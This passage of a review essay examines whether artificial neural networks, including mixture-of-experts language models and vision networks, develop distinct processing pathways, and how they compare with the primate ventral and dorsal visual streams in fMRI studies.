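Networks with consistent routing still depended on experts that had little weight. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert with a weight below 0.025, average accuracy in networks trained without dropout fell from 98.2% to 16.4% (15.1% in a figure caption). They call these networks baseline models but also describe their routing as replicable, so the networks may have been trained with the routing cost.

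Their remedy was expert dropout, which switches off low-weight experts at random during training. The probability of switching off an expert with weight w is

p = 0.8 × (1 − w/0.1) for w below 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

An expert with a weight of 0.025 is therefore off 60% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.05 is off 40% of the time. An expert with a weight of 0.1 or more always stays on. With this training, blocking the low-weight experts lowered accuracy only from 85.8% to 74.4% according to the text, or from 86.5% to 77.7% according to the caption.

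This is a large improvement, partly because dropout trains the network under much the same damage as the test. The result is still valid, since the finished network can work without those experts. It shows that training can produce self-sufficiency, but it gives little reason to expect self-sufficiency in a network that never had such training.

The baseline's collapse is also hard to interpret from the weights alone. Cook and colleagues treat a weight of 0.025 as a contribution of 2.5% to the layer's output, which is true only if the experts' outputs are about equally large. Their recurrent units use a function with no upper limit, so an expert with a weight of 0.02 and an output of 50 would contribute 1.0, as much as an expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of 2. Some of the blocked experts may have contributed far more than their weights indicate, and measuring each expert's actual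 contribution would show whether they did.

Self-sufficiency also has a price. Cook and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.1% for the baseline, 90.1% for the version with the scaled cost alone, and 83.0% once they added dropout. Dropout also reduced the consistency between runs from 0.71 to 0.51. (These accuracies differ from those in the blocking test, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.)

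### Easy tasks and hard tasks

To test whether the pathways were distinct, Cook and colleagues recorded the routing weights over 50 trials of each task and averaged them separately for the periods before the stimulus, during it and during the response. They then sorted the tasks into ten groups with similar weights. In the full model, a few groups were large, some with more than 20 tasks, and many were small. The baseline's tasks were spread more evenly across the groups, and its largest groups were significantly smaller (p = 0.014).

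Group size is an indirect measure of how distinct the pathways are. The sorting program returns ten groups regardless of the data, and a network that sent nearly every task along one route would also produce a very large group. The routing weights are better evidence. Before the stimulus, the full model relied mainly on skip connections, and during the response it brought in different combinations of experts for different tasks. Even so, the large experts had an average weight of only 11% in the group that used them most.

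The routes seem to differ mainly in how much processing they provide. Cook and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long a separate network took to learn it, and harder tasks tended to have more complex routes. The strength of the cost mattered a great deal:

| Version | Average accuracy | Correlation between difficulty and complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | −0.01 |
| Full model | 83.0% | 0.54 |
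| Full model without dropout | 90.1% | 0.55 |
| Cost ten times stronger | 69.0% | −0.57 |
| Cost ten times weaker | 89.7% | 0.62 |

With the stronger penalty, the relationship reverses and hard tasks get the simplest routes, probably because neglecting a hard task gives the network a lower total loss than solving it. The penalty therefore produces sensible routes only within a certain range of strengths.

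Removing the largest expert from every layer had a similar effect. The full model still solved simple tasks with high accuracy but did much worse on difficult ones, while the baseline fell to near chance on all of them. Cook and colleagues compare this pattern to the effects of damage to the multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal brain areas that becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. Patients with this damage struggle with hard problems but usually manage easy ones.

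The lesion test is only half of a double dissociation. The evidence for separate pathways would be much stronger if removing the small experts also hurt easy tasks more than hard ones. The ventral and dorsal pathways also differ in the kind of work they do, whereas a network could pass all of Cook and colleagues' tests with routes that differ only in how much computation they use.

The changes during training are more distinctive. In the full model, hard tasks moved to more complex routes early in training and then gradually to simpler ones, while easy tasks moved to simple routes straight away. The correlation between a task's difficulty and the early rise in its route's complexity was 0.31, compared with about −0.5 for the baseline. Cook and colleagues say that the baseline pushed unsolved tasks onto simple routes because this reduced its routing cost. But the baseline as they define it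 has no routing cost, so either this explanation or the label on the comparison must be wrong.

### Unrelated tasks in one network

A penalty on using large experts favours routes that differ in how much computation they use. Training the network on tasks that need different information may be a more effective way to get routes that process different kinds of information. Scholte and colleagues cite work from 1989 and 1991 in which networks with one hidden layer learned the identity and location of objects better when each hidden node served only one of the two tasks. They also describe how competition between modules can split a problem into parts without instructions. For example, the absolute value function can be split into two straight lines and a switch between them. But most problems can be split in several ways, so a network may find a different division each time it is trained.

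Scholte and colleagues tested their prediction with two versions of AlexNet. Both were trained on the same set of about half a million photographs, each with a three-letter label placed over it in a random size, colour and position. The photographs came from 15 broad categories divided into 234 narrow ones. One network learned two related tasks, naming the broad category and naming the narrow one. The other learned two unrelated tasks, naming the narrow category and reading the label. Only the output layer was divided by task, so any separation in earlier layers had to come from training.

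Both networks learned well. The five best guesses left out the narrow category for 14.0% of images in the related network and 15.2% in the unrelated one. The error rate for reading the label, a task with 15 possible answers, was 4.9% on the same measure.

The researchers then estimated how much each node contributed to each task. They replaced each node's weights with random values around the trained ones, repeated this 100 times, and measured how far the odds of the correct answer moved. In the related network, most nodes in layers 2 to 5 contributed about equally to both tasks. In the unrelated network, many contributed mainly to one. This fits Dobs and colleagues' later finding that face and object recognition came to rely on different filters.

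Scholte and colleagues expected both tasks to share the first layer, because edges and colours are useful for almost any visual task, but they found less sharing there than they had predicted. They suggest this is because reading needs little more than horizontal and vertical lines. Some nodes in every layer of the network trained on unrelated tasks still contributed to both.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

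- The results are a coloured map of the nodes, with no figure for how much sharing each layer has.
- The related tasks are an extreme case. A spaniel is always a dog, so a node that helps to recognise spaniels almost automatically helps with the broad category.
- The random weights had a standard deviation of 1. Trained weights are usually much smaller, so the procedure probably injected strong noise into later layers, which could exaggerate a node's importance.

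The method also scores each node separately, so the experiment gives some support to the idea that unrelated tasks cause distinctness within layers, but it does not test coherence across layers.

Scholte and colleagues also suggest that pathways may separate because this protects earlier learning, though their experiment did not test the idea. When a network learns one task and then another, training on the second often overwrites weights needed for the first. Pathways with no shared weights would avoid this. An animal rarely practises all its skills at once, so this pressure could be stronger in a brain than in a network that learns both tasks from the same images.

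### Nodes that resemble their neighbours

A network's nodes have no physical location, but neurons do, and long connections between them take up space and energy. Scholte and colleagues conjecture that if a network had to learn two unrelated tasks while keeping its wiring short, the nodes for each task would gather in separate places. On this account, learning the tasks divides the nodes by function, and the limit on wiring then separates the groups physically.

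Finzi, Margalit and colleagues (2023) argue in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex* that the tasks may not be necessary. They used a topographic network, in which each node has a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. As Margalit and colleagues explain in a paper on the ventral pathway, training combines an objective that makes the network learn useful representations with a spatial constraint that favours smooth patterns of response across the sheet, so neighbouring nodes should respond to similar things.

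In the preprint *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi and colleagues trained this network on one self-supervised objective and compared it with a large set of human brain scans. The network predicted the responses of the dorsal, lateral and ventral streams, their spatial separation and their differences in function. Networks trained on tasks chosen to suit each stream did poorly. The preprint had not passed peer review when the researchers posted it.

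If the result holds, a network can acquire stream-like regions without a separate task for each. Tasks may still have an effect, because Finzi and colleagues asked a different question from Scholte and colleagues. The spatial constraint directly rewards similar nodes for being close together, so we should expect some grouping on the sheet. A region of similar nodes may still depend on the rest of the network at every stage. Removing one region and checking whether this harms recognition or motion more would test whether the grouping is functional as well as spatial.

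*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* also reports that training models to understand how the world changes over time produced both kinds of visual ability, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of appearance. But it describes the organisation of these abilities in the brain as highly distributed and continuous across the cortex. On that view, one objective can produce both abilities without a sharp boundary between the pathways.

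### Expert routes in language models

Cook and colleagues' network has only nine experts. Language models now commonly use much larger mixtures of experts, in which the router in each layer usually sends a token to only a few experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten leading models with published designs were all of this type at the time of writing. These models are convenient for studying routes because the router's choices are explicit, so researchers don't have to infer them from activations.

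Ye and colleagues ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in layers 8 to 16. They then grouped the tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in every one of those layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", a Chinese term for fats in the blood and the Spanish word for fat. They report thousands of groups like these, although single experts typically respond to many unrelated things.

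Chance cannot explain exact matches if all experts are used equally often. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion routes, so among ten million random routes only one or two pairs would match. Using some experts more than others would raise that number, as heavily used nodes do in image classifiers, but it would not explain why the matching tokens have similar meanings.

The same token can also take different routes. Ye and colleagues plotted 500 routes that the colon took through the 48 layers of another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python code, colons that introduce a list or statement, and colons in clock times followed visibly different bundles of routes. The plotting program had rearranged the experts in each layer to reduce crossings, which makes any bundle look tidier. But it used the same arrangement for all three kinds of colon, so the rearrangement can't have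 created the differences between them.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts (2026)* gives a similar example. At each of three steps, "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared between 14% and 33% of their combined experts. This single pair is weak evidence without a measure of how much "bank" would share between two phrases about rivers. Researchers compared same-meaning and different-meaning uses of words in six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. After correcting for chance overlap, they found significantly more sharing when a word had the same meaning in both sentences.

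This is good evidence of distinctness, and of consistency within a model. The evidence for coherence is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues split each token's running list of numbers into the part that the router can read and the part that it cannot. This is possible because the router only takes weighted sums of the list, so any component at right angles to its weights has no effect on the choice of expert. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the top expert from each part:

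| Part of the list | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by the router | About 99% | About 35% |
| Not readable by the router | About 67% | About 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that what drives the choice in one layer hardly matters in the next. But 35% is well above the 3% expected from random guessing among 32 equally popular experts, so successive choices are clearly related. They propose that each expert alters the unreadable part in a way that prepares the next router's choice, which would mean that the experts on a route form a chain.

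A simpler possible explanation is that each router just reads a different aspect of the same information, since the residual connection carries most of a token's information past every expert. Two words for "overseas" would then follow the same route even if no expert affected any later router's choice. Forcing a token through a different expert in layer 8 and recording which expert the layer 9 router chooses would distinguish the two explanations. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the routers' signals but leave open how this would affect the model's behaviour.

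The results show that groups with a clear meaning are easy to find. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable whether tokens were clustered by the readable part, the unreadable part or the whole list over the same nine layers. Ten samples from a group included 4.3 different tokens on average when clustering by the readable part, but only 1.1 when clustering by the unreadable part, where most groups were repetitions of one word. An interpretable group is therefore weak evidence for a pathway unless it also brings together tokens that look different.

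*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts (2026)* gives several consecutive layers the same router weights, so that routing choices in successive layers agree more closely. In a network with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, this raised the correlation between routing in successive layers from 62% to 85.6%. Some routes came to handle mostly punctuation, and others mostly names or verbs such as "said", but this also happened when each layer had its own router. In tests on models with up to 16 billion parameters, the paper reports that sharing routers improved predictions and made the models less sensitive to disturbances in routing.

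The higher correlation follows partly from the design, because two identical routers that receive nearly the same input tend to make the same choice, whether or not their experts work together. The better predictions are more interesting because they suggest that experts benefit from receiving tokens that a known earlier expert has processed.

None of these studies shows that a second training run would produce the same routes. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models (2025)* comes closest, by training each version of a model from three random starts. The overall scores for expert specialisation varied very little between runs and depended more on the training recipe than on the type of router. But two networks can be equally specialised and still divide the work differently, so similar scores don't establish that the routes were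 the same.

Evidence of separate functions is more direct when training assigns them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a training curriculum to give four experts in each layer different roles: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Early layers mostly used the language experts, and later layers divided the work more among the four. Removing the language experts harmed performance in every domain, while removing the experts for one kind of reasoning did the most harm in their own domain. This is close to the selective damage that brain researchers look for, but AlKhamissi and colleagues had chosen the four roles before training.

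## Comparison of networks with recordings from the brain

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for pathways inside a network and judged them by what the network did. They can also show the same images to a network and to a person in a brain scanner, then check whether parts of the network respond like parts of the visual pathways. A close match would make the comparison with the brain more than an analogy, but it can have several causes, most of which don't require the network to have pathways.

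### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. For each image, fMRI gives one response per voxel, a small block of brain tissue that contains many thousands of cells, and the network gives one activation per node. Voxels and nodes differ in number and have no natural pairing, so researchers need a way to relate them.

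One method is to predict each voxel's response from the nodes in one layer:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here ŷ is the predicted response and a₁ to aₙ are the activations. The experimenter finds the weights with one set of images and tests the predictions on another. A layer often has far more nodes than there are images, so many different sets of weights would fit the first set perfectly. A technique called ridge regression therefore favours small weights, by minimising

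Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σw²

where y is the measured response and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to the new images.

The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is the one Bakhtiari and colleagues used on recordings from mice. It needs no fitted weights. The difference between the responses to images i and j is often

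d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the list of all responses to image i in a brain area or a layer, and r is the correlation between two such lists. The RSA score is the correlation between the table of these differences for the brain area and the table for the layer.

Both methods normally treat a layer as a whole. A high score means that the layer and the brain area contain similar information, but not that any particular nodes form a pathway.

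### The order of areas along the ventral pathway

*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, a primer from 2020, describes a classic study of monkeys by Yamins and colleagues, who trained thousands of convolutional networks to categorise images. According to the primer, the last layer best predicted the responses of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, late in the ventral pathway, while intermediate layers best predicted those of cells in V4.

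In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) looked for the same order in brain scans of one volunteer who had viewed greyscale photographs. Their network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and had learned to classify about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They fitted the weights with 1,750 of the images the volunteer had viewed and tested them on another 120. For each of 25,915 voxels at the back of the brain, they found the layer that gave the best predictions. They kept the 13% of voxels that they could predict from the network better than chance.

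| Brain area | Average best layer | Correlation with measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC (an area for recognising objects) | 4.9 | 0.30 |

Deeper layers therefore match later areas. These four areas follow each other along the ventral pathway, so the result concerns the order of processing within one pathway. It is not evidence that a network has separate pathways, because a network with no internal divisions could produce the same pattern if its features became more complex with depth.

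Güçlü and van Gerven also found that voxels matched to successive layers had more closely related responses than voxels matched to distant layers. They took this as evidence that information travels mainly between neighbouring groups of voxels. But they calculated these relationships from responses predicted by the network, whose successive layers are closely related by design. The predictions would therefore tend to show this pattern whatever the brain does.

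They then tried to predict voxels from single channels and found no one-to-one matches. Every channel that predicted one voxel well also predicted others, and every predictable voxel was predicted by several channels. A chain of single nodes in the network therefore has no obvious counterpart in these scans, though each voxel averages over so many cells that a chain of individual cells would not be visible.

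### One network that fits three pathways

If networks trained to recognise objects resemble the ventral pathway specifically, they should fit the dorsal and lateral pathways less well. Several studies found that they fit all three about equally well, which is odd because the pathways have very different functions. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, argue that the usual measures miss the difference because they are insensitive to rotations of the representational space.

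To see what this means, suppose a layer has two nodes, one for faces and one for houses. Treating the two activations as coordinates on a plane and rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives a second layer:

| Image | Node 1, original | Node 2, original | Node 1, rotated | Node 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| House | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Each node in the original layer responds to one kind of image, while node 2 in the rotated layer responds equally to both. But the distance between the two images is about 1.41 in both layers, so a measure based on distances cannot distinguish the layers. Linear prediction cannot distinguish them either, because multiplying each rotated node's response by 0.71 and adding the results gives the original face node's response, apart from rounding.

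The same problem affects any search for pathways. Suppose half of a layer's nodes carry information about objects and feed one route, while the other half carry information about movement and feed another. After a rotation, every node could carry a mixture of both. The layer would no longer have two separate groups, but it would predict ventral and dorsal voxels as well as before. Fitting both pathways therefore doesn't show that a network has two routes.

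### Sparse Component Alignment

Marvi and colleagues devised a measure that does depend on how individual nodes and voxels respond, which they call Sparse Component Alignment (SCA). It has four steps:

1. Split the table of responses into 20 components, D ≈ RW. D holds the response of every voxel to every image, R holds each component's response to each image, and W holds each component's weight in each voxel. No entry in R or W may be negative.
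2. Give each pair of images a 1 if both produce their strongest response in the same component, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this 50 times, because the program's result varies between runs, and average the tables of ones and zeros.
4. Make the same kind of table for the network's nodes and correlate the two.

The components are sensitive to rotation because the method doesn't allow negative numbers, so it can't build a component by adding some responses and subtracting others. In simulations, SCA scores fell as the researchers rotated artificial data further, while RSA scores for similarity between the rotated and original data stayed high.

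The brain data came from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI scans. Each had viewed 10,000 photographs, including 1,000 that all four saw. The components differed between the pathways. The ventral ones responded to faces, scenes, bodies, food and text, and the lateral ones to group interactions, hand actions and implied motion, among other things. The dorsal components were harder to interpret. The researchers compared each pathway with seven networks, one of them untrained. The trained ones included AlexNet, ResNet-50 and vision transformers, some of which had learned from labels and others without them. They give these scores for AlexNet and say that the other trained networks showed similar patterns:

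| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, trained | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear prediction, untrained | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Only linear prediction gives roughly equal scores for the three pathways, with the dorsal pathway slightly ahead. With RSA, the ventral score is about 1.7 times the dorsal score. With SCA, it is about 3.2 times the dorsal score, and the lateral and dorsal scores are close to those of an untrained network.

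Insensitivity to rotation cannot be the whole explanation, because RSA is also insensitive to it and still favors the ventral pathway. Linear prediction can also amplify weak signals. If a network represents movement only weakly, the regression can give those signals large weights, whereas they would hardly affect the distances that RSA uses.

Another of the paper's measures gives less support to the idea that AlexNet and the ventral pathway share components. It pairs each component in the network with one in the brain and averages the correlations. If the components were the same, the ventral pathway should score clearly higher than the others on this measure too, but the researchers found only a modest similarity in all three pathways. The stronger SCA result may mean that the two systems group images in similar ways without having matching components.

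Poor data from the dorsal pathway could also lower its SCA score. Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that still photographs are not ideal for studying a pathway that responds to movement and guides action. Linear prediction worked best for the dorsal pathway, so noise alone probably does not explain the low score, but extracting stable components may require cleaner data than prediction does.

For AlexNet, the main comparison used the last pooling layer for all three pathways, so it did not test whether different parts of the network matched the ventral and dorsal pathways. The result fits the expectation that a network trained on recognition learns mainly the ventral pathway's function. The two-branch video network of Bakhtiari and colleagues and the simulated cortical sheet of Finzi and colleagues come closer to matching separate parts with separate pathways.

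### Two routes in the cortex

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, looked for routes in the brain data itself. They divided the cortex of all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset into 180 regions per hemisphere. They then used RSA to compare regions in one person with regions in another, and joined the regions that organised the images most similarly.

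Two routes led from early visual cortex. One ran along the lower, inner side of the brain to regions that represent the layout of scenes. The other ran along the outer side, through the motion area MT, to regions that distinguish people and animals from other things. The traditional dorsal pathway did not appear as a main route, perhaps because the images were still photographs.

The researchers then compared the regions with every layer of 17 vision transformers. Early visual cortex matched the shallowest layers best, and the lateral regions matched the deepest. The scene regions matched layers across a broad range of depths. Fourteen language models, which received captions instead of pictures, matched mainly the lateral regions.

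A vision transformer can thus match regions on both of the cortex's routes, but this doesn't show that the network has two routes of its own. Each comparison used a whole layer, so the same nodes may account for both matches. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla also used the best-matching layers to choose the direction of the arrows between regions. They say that the arrows do not show which region influences which. Because the arrows' direction was based on the network's layers, they also can't serve as independent evidence that the brain and the networks process images in the same order.

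Regions whose responses were more similar across people also matched vision models more closely (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit), so part of the difference between regions may reflect how much reliable signal each one provides. The two routes appeared again in BOLD5000, a second dataset of natural scenes, but not in THINGS, whose pictures mostly show single objects. A search for routes inside a network could fail for the same reason if its test images contain little scenery or social activity.

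### Groups of channels that recur across layers and models

*AlignedCut* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) uses brain recordings to find groups of channels that recur in different layers and networks, whereas the methods above use the network to explain the brain.

The researchers studied three vision transformers with 12 layers each: CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches. To make channels comparable between layers and networks, they trained a linear transformation for each layer that converts its channels into a shared set. They trained these transformations to predict one person's fMRI responses from the sum of all the transformed layers. They then ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks and grouped the image patches by their activation patterns in the shared set, about seven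 million patterns in total.

Similar groups appeared in all three networks. The most general division, visible in layer 5 of CLIP, layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 8 of MAE, separated foreground from background, whatever the object was. Groups for particular categories, such as dogs, emerged in later layers. When converted into predicted brain responses, foreground patches were associated with higher activity in V1 to V4 and a face area, and lower activity in two areas for places. Background patches showed the reverse.

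This division resembles the brain's pathways more than a separate route for each category does, because it covers many kinds of object. But the distinction between faces and places does not match the one between the ventral and dorsal pathways, since the face area and one of the place areas both belong to the ventral pathway.

Yang and colleagues also followed patches from one layer to the next, which comes closer to testing coherence across depth. They selected five groups in layer 3 of CLIP and five in layer 4, then measured how often patches moved from each layer-3 group to each layer-4 group. From one layer-3 group, 44% of foreground patches moved to a particular layer-4 group, compared with 16% of background patches. From another, 36% of background patches moved to a different layer-4 group, compared with 6% of foreground patches.

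These figures show that, on average, foreground and background patches take different paths through the shared set of channels, but not that channels in layer 3 cause the activity in layer 4. As with Ye and colleagues' expert routes, successive layers may just read the same information from the residual connection, even though the researchers used only what each layer's attention part adds.

Each channel in the shared set is a weighted mixture of a layer's original channels, so a group that recurs in this set may not correspond to any separate group of nodes. The transformation may also create some of the recurrence, because the researchers trained every layer to help predict the same voxels. Before the transformation, the channels of different networks had almost nothing in common. Repeating the procedure with scrambled brain responses would show how much of the agreement depends on real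 brain data. Removing a group of original channels would test whether the network uses that group as a unit.

### Blurry grey images before sharp coloured ones

Some networks develop nodes that resemble known types of brain cell, though the nodes and cells have not been compared directly on the same images. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) studied the division between magnocellular and parvocellular cells, which begins in the retina, before signals reach V1. Magnocellular cells respond to coarse patterns and rapid change but hardly to colour, while parvocellular cells respond to fine detail and most also respond to colour. The magnocellular system provides strong input to the dorsal pathway.

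Newborn babies see poorly and have little colour vision. The researchers proposed that the first cells to develop become tuned to coarse, colourless patterns because that is all they receive, while later cells can use detail and colour. They tested this with a modified AlexNet with 48 filters in its first layer. They trained one version on sharp colour photographs for 200 passes through ImageNet, and the other on blurry grey photographs for the first 100 passes and sharp colour ones for the rest.

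The second version developed many first-layer filters that, like magnocellular cells, responded most strongly to coarse patterns and did not respond to colour. These filters remained after the 100 passes of training on sharp colour images that followed. The other filters were more varied, and some resembled parvocellular cells. The version trained only on sharp images did not develop a comparable magnocellular-like group. These results held across five random starts and several changes to the network and the training schedule.

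The researchers then used pictures with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin. The network that began with blurry images relied more on shape. Switching off the filters least sensitive to colour, less than a quarter of the total, eliminated this preference. Switching off the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had much less effect. The magnocellular-like filters therefore seem to have a distinct function, although this is only half of a double dissociation.

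The paper does not establish that these filters are the start of separate pathways, because Vogelsang and colleagues classified nodes only in the first layer. For later layers, they measured how similar the activations were for coloured and grey versions of an image, and for sharp and blurred versions. The activations were more similar at every depth in the network that had started with blurry images. This shows that the early training affected the whole network, but not that the magnocellular-like filters send their signals to one group of later nodes and the parvocellular-like filters to another. The nodes right after the first layer could already combine both kinds of input.

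A first test would be to follow the strongest weights from each kind of filter into the second layer. If second-layer nodes tended to take input mainly from one kind, the experimenter could continue through the network and compare the result with shuffled weights. The division might still not be sharp, because Vogelsang and colleagues say their two groups of filters may be parts of a continuum. Their comparison with the brain also relies on the general properties of the two cell types, so it doesn't show that the filters and real cells respond alike to the same pictures.

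### Untrained networks that resemble the visual cortex

A network with random weights has not learned any pathways, so if it matches the brain nearly as well as a trained network does, the trained network's match is poor evidence that training created pathways. In the AlexNet comparison above, the untrained network's linear prediction score was about half the trained network's in each of the three pathways.

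In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported a much smaller gap between untrained and trained networks. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional designs came close to classic trained models. Width probably helps because a wider layer gives the regression more random features to combine, and some combinations will happen to resemble a voxel's responses. The convolutional design also helps because it builds features from small patches of the image and combines them over larger areas, much as the visual cortex does.

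*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, a workshop paper, reports that networks with random weights matched brain recordings better than trained classifiers did, on both linear prediction and representational similarity analysis (RSA). However, a search program had selected the networks' designs for how well they matched the brain, so the networks had benefited from brain data even though their weights were untrained.

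Some claims of this kind depend on how researchers prepare the data. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported an RSA score for V1 of 0.053 for an untrained network and 0.022 for a trained one. The same researcher, Leutenegger, later revised the claim in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), tracing the advantage to a pattern of response common to all the images, in which some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the picture shows. When researchers leave this pattern in the data, the RSA table for V1 mainly reflects how strongly each image activates the area, which depends on the image's contrast. The untrained network's table reflected this strength of response even more than the trained network's did.

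Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005 in the THINGS data. With linear prediction, the trained network scored higher in both THINGS and the Natural Scenes Dataset, and did so for all eight people in the latter. These results show that a choice in data preparation can reverse which network looks more like the brain. However, they come from a single researcher's preprint, and its main comparison used small networks and only V1, so they do not overturn the results for wide networks or later areas.

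Leutenegger also predicted activity in V1 from only two maps of each image, one of brightness and one of local contrast. These predictions were better than those of every network, trained or untrained. A network can therefore match V1 to some extent by preserving simple properties of the image, even if its processing does not resemble V1's.

*AlignedCut* and the study of two cortical routes used only pretrained models, so it is unclear how much of the models' agreement with the brain came from training.
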